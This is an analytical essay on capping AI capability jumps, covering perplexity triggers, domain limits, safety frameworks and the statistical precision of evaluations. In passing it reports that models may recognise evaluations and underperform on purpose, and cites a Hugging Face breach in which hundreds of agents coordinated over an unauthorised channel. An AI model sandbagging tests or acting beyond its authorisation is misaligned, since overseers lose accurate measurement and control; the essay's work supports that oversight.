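Vladimir Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress the measure misses. He took 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the log-perplexity of the base model beneath each one. (A base model is what comes out of pretraining, before any further training.) He then fitted a simple equation:

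ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

ECI is the model's score on Epoch's general index. The value of c is the yearly rise in scores among models with equally good base models, which Ivanov estimated at 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era, so about 52% of that pace would have remained with log-perplexity held constant.

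Ivanov concludes that a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress if the result carries over to the leading closed models, though he is not sure that it does. He adds that halving the pace might still be worthwhile. His equation fits well (R² = 0.90), and log-perplexity clearly contains information about general ability. But a cap on it alone would give developers a strong incentive to get around the limit by moving money and researchers into later training, which could then progress faster than it did in his sample.

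Google DeepMind researchers have objected that a low score does not guarantee accuracy either, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A model can become better at predicting what people write without becoming more truthful. This objection matters less for a step limit than the one about reasoning, because a model can be dangerous without being reliable.

### Comparing one score with another

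Two models that predict a text equally well can have different log-perplexities if they use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models give a text the same probability, with a total error of 200 on the logarithmic scale. If the first model's tokenizer splits the text into 250 tokens and the second's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. This difference of 0.20 is larger than the fall in log-perplexity from GPT-4 to the model that began solving open mathematics problems.

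Microsoft avoided this problem when it reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, because the model uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let Microsoft test it on the same code. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, says this score puts the model close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. In his statement, which thezvi quotes, he calls the access to OpenAI's test set a special case and suggests that companies might report bits per byte instead. That measure divides total error by the text's length in bytes, so the two models in the example would both score about 0.29. Scores on different texts still wouldn't be comparable, so companies would need a shared test set.

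A step limit makes comparison somewhat easier if each developer's candidate is compared only with that developer's last cleared model. thezvi similarly argues, about disclosure, that the trend within one family of models matters most at first. But developers also change tokenizers between their own models. OpenAI adopted a new one with GPT-4o, and some readers worry that its chart does not correct for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, and an uncorrected score would understate progress since GPT-4.

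The choice of text raises another doubt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. As Ivanov describes the objection, recent models have trained more heavily on code, so a test made of code overstates their general improvement. Ivanov also measured his models on web text and on a mixture of other data. The scores correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed. This makes Ord's explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since Ivanov tested neither OpenAI's models nor its codebase. thezvi also doubts the explanation but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Pachocki accepts that the choice of text can mislead, since predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they trained on.

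A legal limit would also give developers, for the first time, a reason to make their scores worse. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that can never output the letter Z. The model gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its log-perplexity is infinite, yet it could be as capable as any other model. A less obvious trick would be to take a tenth of the probability from every prediction and spread it evenly over all possible tokens. The model would still rank the tokens in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by up to 0.105, enough to hide several steps of 0.02. An inspector could catch this by noticing that the model never gave any token a probability above about 90%. Subtler tricks would be harder to find, so a regulator would need access to the model itself and not just the reported number.

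### What a pooled index hides

An index built from benchmarks does include the gains from reasoning training. Epoch AI designed its general index to capture broad ability, as an IQ test tries to. Each model needs results on at least four benchmarks, but these can differ between models. If one model has taken tests A and B and another has taken B and C, their results on B connect A and C. Overlaps like this let Epoch place every model on one scale. Benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard for a model provide little information about its exact score.

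A general measure can understate a jump in one domain because it pools results from many. Epoch itself warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field. Suppose a baseline model scores 50% on each of twelve benchmarks, only one of which tests cyber skills. All twelve have equal difficulty and a slope of 1. The candidate model scores 95% on the cyber benchmark and 50% on the others. Its average is about 54%, and the capability score that best fits all twelve benchmarks is 0.15 higher than the baseline's. The capability score fitted to the cyber benchmark alone is 2.9 higher, an increase almost twenty times as large.

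Epoch's general index could miss even more than that, because Epoch AI's separate cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general one leaves out, and a jump on those would not move the general score. A regulator could add them, but would then have to decide how many cyber tests to include for each test of mathematics or biology. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* notes that such choices are often subjective and can stretch or compress parts of the scale. Under a step limit, these choices would also determine how large a jump in cyber offence could go unnoticed in the general score.

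Developers could also exploit the pooling of benchmarks into one score. Epoch runs its own tests and collects independent ones because it worries that companies report only their best results. A company facing a step limit would be tempted to do the opposite and leave out the benchmarks on which its candidate had improved most. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the benchmarks and run all of them on both models.

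### A general trigger and domain verdicts

A general measure is most useful for warning about abilities that nobody has thought to test, but it doesn't identify the domain. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with transformative abilities in both cybersecurity and mathematics. The same fall to 0.70 could bring a leap in virology or another in mathematics.

A regulator could therefore use a general measure to decide when to test a model and domain tests to decide whether it has broken the limit. Pachocki's mention of "other measurements" leaves room for such a design, but he does not describe one. It might work like this:

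1. The developer measures the log-perplexity of each checkpoint on text that the regulator has chosen and kept secret.
2. If the score falls 0.02 below the baseline model's, testers run the domain tests on that checkpoint. They run them again after each further fall of 0.02.
3. A second trigger covers progress after pretraining. It could be a rise of 2 points on a pooled index, or a set amount of compute spent on reinforcement learning.
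4. The candidate passes only if its gain in every domain is within that domain's limit.
5. Every candidate takes the domain tests before clearance, even if neither trigger has gone off.

Suppose a candidate's log-perplexity is 0.03 below the baseline's, and domain tests show gains of 1 point in biology and 6 in cyber offence. If the limit is 3 points in each domain, the candidate fails on cyber offence, and the developer knows what to fix. The fifth rule exists because a specialised model might set off neither trigger. The triggers can be sensitive because a false alarm only adds a round of tests.

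The difficult case is a large general improvement with no matching gain in any tested domain. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, or the model may have improved at something they do not test. Neither possibility justifies clearing the model quickly, so the regulator could delay clearance for a fixed period while testers try harder to draw out its abilities and look for gains in other domains. If they find nothing, the regulator would then clear the model.

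Pachocki's approach would be stricter, since a general limit could stop a model even if nobody had found a dangerous ability. One argument for it is that he expects models to get better at recognising evaluations. A model that recognised a cyber test might deliberately underperform, which would probably be harder to do while predicting ordinary code. But a general limit might also delay a harmless model until there were safeguards against a danger nobody can identify. A loose general limit alongside the domain limits might be a reasonable compromise. A limit set at a fall of 0.10, for example, would stop only jumps that would have taken more than four years at the pace before 2026. After a jump that large, experience with the baseline model would be a poor guide to how the new one might fail.

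## How to divide capability into domains

A regulator that wants a separate limit for each domain must first decide what the domains are. If it chooses too few, averaging can still hide a jump within a domain, such as a jump in one of ten cyber skills. Giving each skill its own limit would catch that jump, but testers would then need to run ten sets of tests on both models, with ten chances of a false alarm instead of one.

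How finely to divide capability depends on how closely skills improve together. Two skills can share a domain if they always improve by the same amount, because a test of either one reveals a jump in both. If they can improve separately and a jump in either would be dangerous, they need separate limits.

### What makes a good domain

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five criteria for tracking a capability: the risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. These help a company decide which dangers to prepare for, but a regulator would need further criteria to decide where one domain ends and the next begins.

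A domain should have its own path to harm, since otherwise nobody can say how large a capability jump is too large. "Help with making chemical weapons" meets this requirement, but "chemistry" does not, because a model could become far better at designing batteries without becoming more dangerous.

The domain also needs tests that measure it separately from other capabilities. Models usually fail at very long conversations because they lose track of what was said earlier. If those conversations were the only tests of persuasion, a model with a better memory would appear to have become more persuasive. Capability in the domain should also be able to improve independently of other domains. If it can't, a separate limit adds work without catching any jumps that the other limits would miss.

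Finally, developers should not be able to exploit the boundaries between domains. Finding a software bug to fix it starts with the same work as finding one to use in an attack. If cyber offence had a tight limit and software engineering a loose one, a developer could argue that a large gain in finding bugs belonged to software engineering. A regulator can prevent this by defining each domain as a list of tests rather than a written description, and by letting one test count in two domains. Counting a test twice does no harm because nobody adds the domain scores together.

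### How far abilities rise together

Researchers study whether abilities move together using factor analysis and a close relative, principal component analysis. Both methods look for a few underlying quantities that could account for the differences between models on many tests. If a single quantity accounts for most of the differences, a model that is good at one thing is usually good at the rest. In the simplest case, every pair of tests has the same correlation, r. With n tests, the first component then accounts for this share of the variance (the total variation in scores):

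share = (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

Ten tests that all correlate at 0.8 give a share of 82%.

Early studies found shares of about that size. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Ryan Burnell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. David Ilić reported in the same year that one general factor accounted for 85% of the variance on public leaderboards, the larger of which covered 1,232 models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) studied about 100 public models. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three for about 97%. The second component mainly reflected reasoning in mathematics and code, and the third reflected programming.

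Those models are now old, and most came before reasoning training. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI repeated the exercise on newer ones in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) and again found a dominant general component. Models that scored high on his second component were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models fitted that description best.

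The large shares arise partly because studies include both tiny models and the best available ones. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate strongly among children aged two to twelve because both grow with age, but teaching a child more words would not increase their shoe size. The choice of tests matters too. Most of these benchmarks cover general knowledge, reasoning and code, so they are weak evidence on whether cyber offence and biology capabilities rise together.

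### Why the next step can still be uneven

A general factor describes how past models differ, whereas a step limit applies to the gain from one model to the next. Suppose four successive models score 10, 20, 22 and 40 in cyber offence and 10, 12, 30 and 32 in biology. The scores have a correlation of 0.80 because both rise over time. But the gains are 10, 2 and 18 in cyber offence and 2, 18 and 2 in biology. These have a correlation of −0.87, because each large gain in one domain came with a small gain in the other. A regulator deciding whether two skills can share a domain should therefore use the correlation between gains, not scores.

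A second calculation shows how likely an uneven step might be. Let a model's score in each domain be the sum of two parts:

score in domain d = general ability + specific strength in d

Suppose that, across past models, general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and domain-specific strength has one of 5. General ability then accounts for 80% of the variance, as in the study by Ruan and colleagues. Suppose also that a new model improves on the baseline model by 3 points in general ability, and the limit is 10 points in each of eight domains. If the new model's domain-specific strengths are unrelated to the baseline model's, and both follow a normal distribution, the new model has about a 16% chance of exceeding the limit in any given domain and about a 75% chance of exceeding it in at least one.

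That is probably too pessimistic, because successive models from one developer share much of their data and training. If their specific strengths correlate at 0.8, the chance of at least one violation falls to about 10%. But general ability accounts for 80% of the variance in both cases, so a regulator can't use that share alone to predict whether a new model will make similar gains across domains.

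Developers also choose which abilities to improve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Lexin Zhou and colleagues, 2025) scored language models on 18 dimensions of ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size, while training to reason at length raised logical reasoning, abstraction and social understanding. A developer that switches from enlarging its models to training them to reason will therefore see a different pattern of gains than its past models showed. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) calls performance "jagged" because systems that excel at hard mathematics and science still fail at some tasks that look simple.

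The general factor is still useful for planning tests. If a candidate's general score rises by 3 points, testers can expect a rise of about that size in each domain and look most closely at the domains that differ.

### Dividing by threat

Most companies that publish safety frameworks divide capability by the harm they fear. OpenAI has three tracked categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It says it has mature tests and continuing safeguards for these. It also has five research categories, which could pose severe risks but do not yet meet the criteria for tracked categories.

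Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, only Google DeepMind covered all four of the domains they suggest: cyber offence, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons), harmful manipulation and automated machine-learning research. It also covered some loss-of-control risks. In September 2026, Google added tracked tiers below its critical levels for CBRN and misalignment, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report for Google's newest model, assesses CBRN at both the tracked and critical levels. The extra tiers could make a jump easier to notice, but they are still thresholds and do not measure the jump's size.

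The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, names four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The table compares these lists with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July.

| Area | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Covered | Two thresholds, for non-novel and novel weapons | Named |
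| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research category | Covered | None | Named |
| Cyber offence | Tracked | Covered | None | Named |
| Harmful manipulation | Outside the framework | Covered | None | Named |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Covered | One threshold | Not one of the four |
| Misaligned or uncontrolled AI | Research categories, such as deliberate underperformance | Covered | One threshold | Named |

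Only chemical and biological weapons are full categories in every list. The most striking omission is cyber offence from Anthropic's list. Anthropic's earlier policy had no formal cyber category but described cyber operations as under "active assessment". As Anterola and colleagues recount, version 2.2 warned that a model able to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and does not mention cyber operations in its table of thresholds. The new policy also dropped radiological and nuclear risks.

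Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic gave no explanation. They suggest that the company may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does define catastrophic risk narrowly, as something like an existential threat or the destabilisation of global systems, and says its policy focuses on the risks it prioritises most and is not a complete list. It has continued to test cyber skills, but the policy doesn't require it to add safeguards if those skills improve.

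Claude Mythos, the model whose cyber skills alarmed government and industry, came out less than two months after the change. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. If each company chose its own domains for a step limit, a jump like this would break the rule at OpenAI but not at Anthropic. A common list would have to come from a regulator or an agreement between companies.

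Even when two frameworks name the same domain, they can assess different things. OpenAI's High level for cyber describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much extra harm to expect from it. Anterola and colleagues note that a model could therefore meet OpenAI's definition without meeting Google DeepMind's. For a step limit, the tests matter more than the domain's name, because two regulators that both limit "cyber" but use different tests will measure different steps.

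Companies rarely justify their choice of domains. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four domains, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on explaining their exclusions. OpenAI and Meta both publish criteria for including a risk, but neither explains why the excluded risks don't meet them. Cohere says it left out nuclear risks and self-replication because the studies of whether such capabilities will arise and cause harm are methodologically immature. That may be a fair reason not to set a precise limit, but it leaves the least understood dangers without any limit.

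Two of the areas in the table don't quite fit the criteria for a good domain. Automated AI research doesn't harm anyone directly, but it deserves a limit because, as Anthropic notes, faster AI research could make every other threat develop quickly. Misalignment doesn't quite fit because Anthropic's threshold depends partly on how heavily people rely on a system and how much access it has, which aren't properties of the model. Testers could limit the growth of abilities that make a misaligned model dangerous, such as working unnoticed, but would need a separate rule for access.

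### Dividing by cognitive ability

A regulator could instead divide capability into mental abilities, as psychologists do. Zhou and colleagues' 18 dimensions belong to a framework called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels, and include spatial reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences. A language model rated how much of each ability 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks require, on a scale from 0 to 5 and above. People rated a sample of the questions to check the model's ratings. A model's score on a dimension is roughly the level at which it correctly answers half the questions that require no higher level on any other dimension.

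ADeLe has a clear advantage over Epoch's general index for a step limit because a model's score does not change when testers add other models. The measured size of a step therefore stays the same. ADeLe can also identify tests that measure the wrong abilities. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks require abilities outside their stated subject or fail to require some within it. Identifying these benchmarks helps meet the requirement that each domain have its own tests.

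Separating the abilities completely is harder. A question may need level 4 in formal sciences and level 3 in natural sciences. If a model fails it only because it is weak in natural sciences, ADeLe still counts the failure against its formal sciences score. Training in natural sciences could then make the model appear to have improved in both. The current questions also have no ratings above 5, a level some models have already passed, and they do not test models that use tools or act as agents.

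*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes ten categories from a leading theory of human intelligence, including working memory, visual processing and speed. Each category is worth 10% of the total score, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but the 30-point rise doesn't show that one category, storing long-term memories, stayed at zero.

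Both schemes are poorly suited to setting limits because mental abilities have no path to harm of their own. Nobody can say how many points of spatial reasoning are too many, and a limit on logical reasoning would restrict progress in medicine as much as in cyber offence. The schemes are better suited to detecting changes that a list of threats might miss. For example, a model that suddenly became able to store long-term memories might be able to pursue a plan for weeks, which would matter in almost every threat domain. A regulator could respond to such a jump by ordering more tests without treating it as a violation.

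### Dividing by stage

The third option is to divide a harmful process into its stages and limit improvement at each one. The chance of completing the whole process is again the product of the chances at each stage, but Anterola and colleagues give every stage of a cyberattack its own success rate, which shows where the bottlenecks are. If a three-stage attack has success rates of 90%, 90% and 5%, the chance of completing it is 4.1%. Raising the first rate by 5 points increases that chance to 4.3%, whereas raising the third by 5 points doubles it to 8.1%. A sensible regulator would therefore set a tight limit on the third stage and a loose one on the first, at least until the third stops being the bottleneck.

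Some stages offer a choice of routes. An attacker might get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If the routes are independent and the attacker can try both, the chance of getting in is:

p_access = 1 − (1 − p_deception) × (1 − p_flaw)

If deception already works 90% of the time, raising the success rate of exploiting flaws from 30% to 60% increases the overall chance of getting in only from 93% to 96%. Under a separate limit on exploiting flaws, this would count as a 30-point jump, even though access had improved by only 3 points. Splitting a domain too finely can therefore block a model for a gain that hardly matters, at least against that target. The regulator could avoid this by setting one limit for the whole stage and testing it with every route open.

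Stages work best for harms with a known sequence, though a new method of attack may skip some stages. They fit poorly with harmful manipulation, which often has no clear sequence. A workable compromise is to define the main domains by threat, divide each threat into stages where the sequence is known, and keep cognitive abilities as a check for changes elsewhere.

### What one biology score would hide

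A threat domain may need several scores, as biology shows. Multiple-choice tests of written knowledge are close to saturation, so they can measure little further improvement in leading models. Tests of practical troubleshooting measure whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, a skill people usually learn from experience. In the *Virology Capabilities Test*, by Jasper Götting and colleagues (2025), expert virologists averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. The model outscored most experts, but later models still had plenty of room to improve.

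The measured benefit of AI help on whole tasks has been smaller and less even. In a randomised laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, novices with AI help were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of tasks than novices with only the internet, though they seemed to do better on some tasks.

These results leave companies unsure how dangerous a model is. In 2025, several released models with stronger safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. A single biology score would hide the reason for that uncertainty. Suppose three successive models get these results, out of 100:

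| Test | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written knowledge | 94 | 95 | 95 |
| Practical troubleshooting | 44 | 56 | 58 |
| Whole tasks | 6 | 7 | 19 |
| Average | 48.0 | 52.7 | 57.3 |

The average rises by 4.7 points each time, so both new models would stay within a limit of 5 points. But the second model mainly improved at troubleshooting, while the third completes almost three times as many whole tasks as the second, which is much closer to the kind of jump people fear.

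The knowledge test accounts for a third of the average but can rise by at most 6 points from the first model's score, so it mostly dilutes gains in the other tests. A regulator could drop it from the domain score and set separate limits for troubleshooting and whole tasks. With a limit of 15 points for troubleshooting and 5 for whole tasks, the second model would pass and the third would not.

If testers dropped the knowledge test, they would lose a possible warning sign, because a bad score might lead them to suspect that the candidate model was hiding what it knew. They could keep the test for that purpose without counting it towards the step.

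### Harms that cross domains

Some harms need abilities from several domains at once. Suppose an attack on a power company requires a model to deceive an employee, break into a control system and then operate for days without human help. If the model succeeds at these 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, it completes the attack 6% of the time. Its successor gains 10 percentage points in each ability and completes the attack 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). A limit of 10 points per domain would allow this jump, even though the attack is now twice as likely to succeed. It would also allow a third model to gain another 10 points in each ability, which would raise the chance of success to 21%.

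The problem grows with the number of domains an attack needs. If a limit allows the success rate in each domain to rise by a factor of f, an attack that needs k domains can become f^k times as likely to succeed. With f = 1.25, an attack that needs three domains can become about twice as likely to succeed, and one that needs five about three times as likely.

One remedy is to add a combined-task domain with its own limit and tests that require several abilities in one long exercise. In the power company example, a limit of 5 points on completed attacks would stop the second model, which gained 6. The combined test would also capture correlation between phases, which Anterola and colleagues neglect when they multiply the success rates for successive phases. A model that plans well may do better at every stage of the same attack, so its real chance of completing the attack would be higher than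 the product of those rates.

Testing every combination is impossible in practice. Six domains form 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and a single pair can appear in many different attacks. Testers would have to choose a few combinations that experts consider plausible and severe, and would probably miss some. Like long cyberattack tasks, combined tasks also need partial credit for the stages reached, because models may rarely complete them at first.

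A cheaper remedy uses the domain results that testers already have. The regulator adds up the proportional gains across the domains that an attack requires:

sum over domains of ln(p_new / p_old) ≤ L

In the example, the sum is ln(40/30) + ln(50/40) + ln(60/50), which equals ln 2, or 0.69. A limit of 0.41 would allow the chance of a completed attack to rise by about half, so it would block the second model. The calculation needs no additional tests, but it works only if each domain's score is the chance of completing a necessary part of the attack, rather than an index of general cyber skill. The calculation seems best suited to choosing which combinations to test directly.

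### Abilities that no domain names

None of the lists in the table above includes coordination between agents, which was part of the incident at Hugging Face. Breaking into the site required cyber skills, which most of the lists cover, but hundreds of agents also worked together over an unauthorised channel. A model could become much better at coordinating with copies of itself without scoring any higher on a cyber test that uses one agent.

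Sometimes a company names a danger but does not test for it. Anthropic defines its threshold for automated research broadly enough to include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now it tests only AI research, because models are probably strongest there and assessment is easier. If a limit on capability jumps relied on the same tests, a jump in weapons research would go unmeasured unless it also showed up in the AI research tests.

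A catch-all domain could cover some of these gaps with a broad mixture of tasks not tied to any particular threat, including some with many agents and some in unfamiliar settings. An average over all the tasks would hide a jump in a few of them, so counting the tasks with large gains works better.

Testers could list every task on which the candidate gained at least 30 points and look for what those tasks have in common. If they found five and all of them required several agents to coordinate, the regulator would have identified a possible new domain. If the tasks had nothing in common, the gains might be due to chance, and testers would repeat the tasks before drawing a conclusion. ADeLe's ratings of what each task demands could help with the comparison.

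A large gain in the catch-all domain, like a jump in a general measure, should lead to further tests rather than automatic rejection, because most unexpected abilities, such as playing an obscure board game, are harmless.

Even a good mixture contains only tasks that somebody thought to include. In open-ended red-teaming, people explore more freely by giving a model tools, unusual goals and plenty of time. The company frameworks barely address this. Stelling and colleagues found that Amazon and G42 indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks and that NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks", but none of the three companies described how it would search for such risks. Companies that sign the EU Code, by contrast, must look for systemic risks beyond the four it names.

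The list of domains will also need regular revision. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that would test models for cyber, biological and agentic risks and update its evaluations quarterly (Business Standard, *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*). With a fixed schedule, revising the list doesn't have to wait for a crisis. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework after finding that Astra might have reached a critical level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Much of that framework dates from 2023 (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*).

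When a domain's definition changes, testers enforcing a step limit must retest the baseline model, because its old score was measured under the old definition. With a level threshold, they only have to apply the new definition to the next model. Definitions can change often. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research twice and its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons once. The February version of the weapons threshold described significant help to teams backed by experts in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version describes a model that can replace scarce specialists in work on weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

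The same applies to a new domain, where the baseline model has no score. Developers would have to keep a working copy of the last cleared model, along with the scaffold and settings that testers used, and let the regulator retest it whenever the list of domains changed. Otherwise the regulator would have no baseline score to compare with the first model tested in a new domain, and could not limit that model's jump in capability there.

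A regulator should also make it easier to add a domain than to remove one. It could add a domain as soon as testers found a credible path to harm, with a provisional limit until better tests were ready. Removing a domain should require published reasons and a waiting period of at least one clearance, so that a developer expecting a large jump could not get the relevant domain removed first. If the list changed while a candidate was under review, the candidate would have to satisfy both the old and new lists.

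## How small a change a test can resolve

Even a well-chosen domain test measures a capability step only approximately. It contains a few of the many items (questions or tasks) that testers could have set, and a model that solves an item today may fail it tomorrow. If the limit is 5 points and the measured step is 4, the true step could easily be 2 or 7. Before enforcing a limit, a regulator has to know how large these chance errors are and how many items would make them small enough.

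### Error in a score and in a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's items as a random sample from a much larger set that nobody will ever write out in full. A model's true score is what it would get on the whole set. The standard error is the typical distance between that true score and the score on the sample. For items that are simply right or wrong, it is:

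standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true share of items the model gets right and n is the number of items. With 1,000 items and p = 0.5, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.1 points, on each side of the score. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

The difference between two models' scores includes the errors of both. If each model is tested on a separate set of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points and the interval extends 4.4 points on each side. A measured improvement of 4 points would then be compatible with no true improvement or with one of 8 points.

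Giving both models the same items reduces this error. The variance of the difference, which is its standard error squared, becomes:

variance = 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)/n

The formula assumes that the two models score about equally well. The correlation ρ is 1 if they always succeed and fail on the same items, and 0 if their results are unrelated. Shared items help because a sample that happens to be easy raises both scores and leaves the difference about the same. At ρ = 0.5 the variance halves, and the standard error in the example falls from 2.2 points to 1.6. Miller recommends this paired design wherever possible because it improves precision without more testing.

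Testers can also calculate the variance by counting the items on which the two models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that items both models get right, or both get wrong, don't show which model is better. If the models disagree on a share d of the n items, the variance of the difference is roughly d/n. With p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, they disagree on 25% of the items.

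Two models can get the same score on a test and still disagree on many of its items. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between a model and a compressed version of it on the same test. The two scores were identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In one of Singh's own experiments, two compressed versions of a model scored within 0.6 points of each other on 1,000 mathematics problems but disagreed on almost 18% of them.

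### Related questions and repeated runs

The formulas above treat each item as independent, which is wrong for items that come in groups. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. When Miller allowed for this with results from Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP was about three times as large, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The standard error was 1.9 times as large for MGSM, which asks each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, and 1.1 times as large for RACE-H, another reading test. A biology test with fifty questions about one laboratory protocol is likely to have the same problem.

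Running a model several times on each question reduces the random variation in its answers, but not the variation that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example of a 198-question test, two models must differ by 13.2 points for testers to detect the difference reliably. Sampling ten answers to each question lowers this to 7.5 points. On the same assumptions, no number of further answers would lower it below 6.6.

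Extra runs can add even less information on long tasks. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks, each run 13 times. Runs of the same task were so similar that the 13 runs gave only as much information as about five independent runs in some cases and one in others, depending on the model and the outcome measured. Adding tasks would have helped more than repeating the same ones.

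Testers learn almost nothing from repeating a task that a model always solves. On tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

A better method is available for multiple-choice questions that a model answers without reasoning first. Testers can read off the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes all the luck from its answers. Miller advises against trying to reduce luck by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into its choice of words, because this can change the score itself. In one of his examples, the average score rises from 67% to 75% with no change in the model. If testers lowered the temperature for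 the candidate but not the baseline, they would measure an 8-point step that did not exist.

### The minimum detectable step

The minimum detectable step is the smallest true difference that a test will detect with a stated probability, called its power. To detect a difference means to measure one so large that two equally capable models would rarely produce it by chance. If the regulator accepts a false alarm 5% of the time and wants 80% power, the formula is:

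minimum detectable step = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error

The measured difference must exceed 1.645 standard errors, a threshold that chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. A true step must be 0.842 standard errors above that threshold to be detected in 80% of tests. Both numbers come from the normal distribution. Testing for a change in either direction raises the threshold to 1.96 standard errors, so it requires more items.

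The table gives the minimum detectable step in percentage points. The last column assumes that both models score about 50%.

| Items | Same items, models disagree on 10% | Same items, models disagree on 25% | Different items for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.2 | 16.1 | 22.7 |
| 200 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| 5,000 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 |

Many published tests are near the top of this table. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compared ways of controlling AI agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. Even if every change were in the same direction, at least six tasks (10 points) would have to change for the comparison to detect a difference. A true 5-point improvement would have gone undetected 92% of the time, and detecting it reliably would have taken 157 tasks.

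The minimum detectable step depends on how often the two models disagree as well as on the number of items. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items in twelve languages, reports this step at a stricter false-alarm rate of 1%. Two systems that disagree on 3% of the items must differ by 3.3 points to be told apart, and two that disagree on 25% must differ by 9.5. Within a single language, which has only about 26 items, systems that disagree on 25% would have to differ by more than 33 points, so the benchmark doesn't rank systems by language.

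A checkpoint from a few weeks after the baseline will probably agree with it on most items, but a model trained by a new method may not. The same test could resolve a step of 3 points for one candidate and miss a step of 6 for another. Testers won't know the disagreement rate until they have run the test, but they can assume the highest rate they consider plausible. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026) proposes this for compressed models. Test designers would fix the number of items, the assumed disagreement rate, the error rate and the power before seeing any results, and publish the minimum detectable effect that follows. A regulator could do the same for each domain, which would stop anyone from later dismissing an unwelcome result as too noisy.

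### A jump not found and a jump ruled out

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) measured an effect of 0.009 with a test that could reliably detect only effects of about 0.033 or larger. It concluded that its null result was at least as consistent with a small real effect as with none. Telling the two apart would have taken ten to fifteen times as many items.

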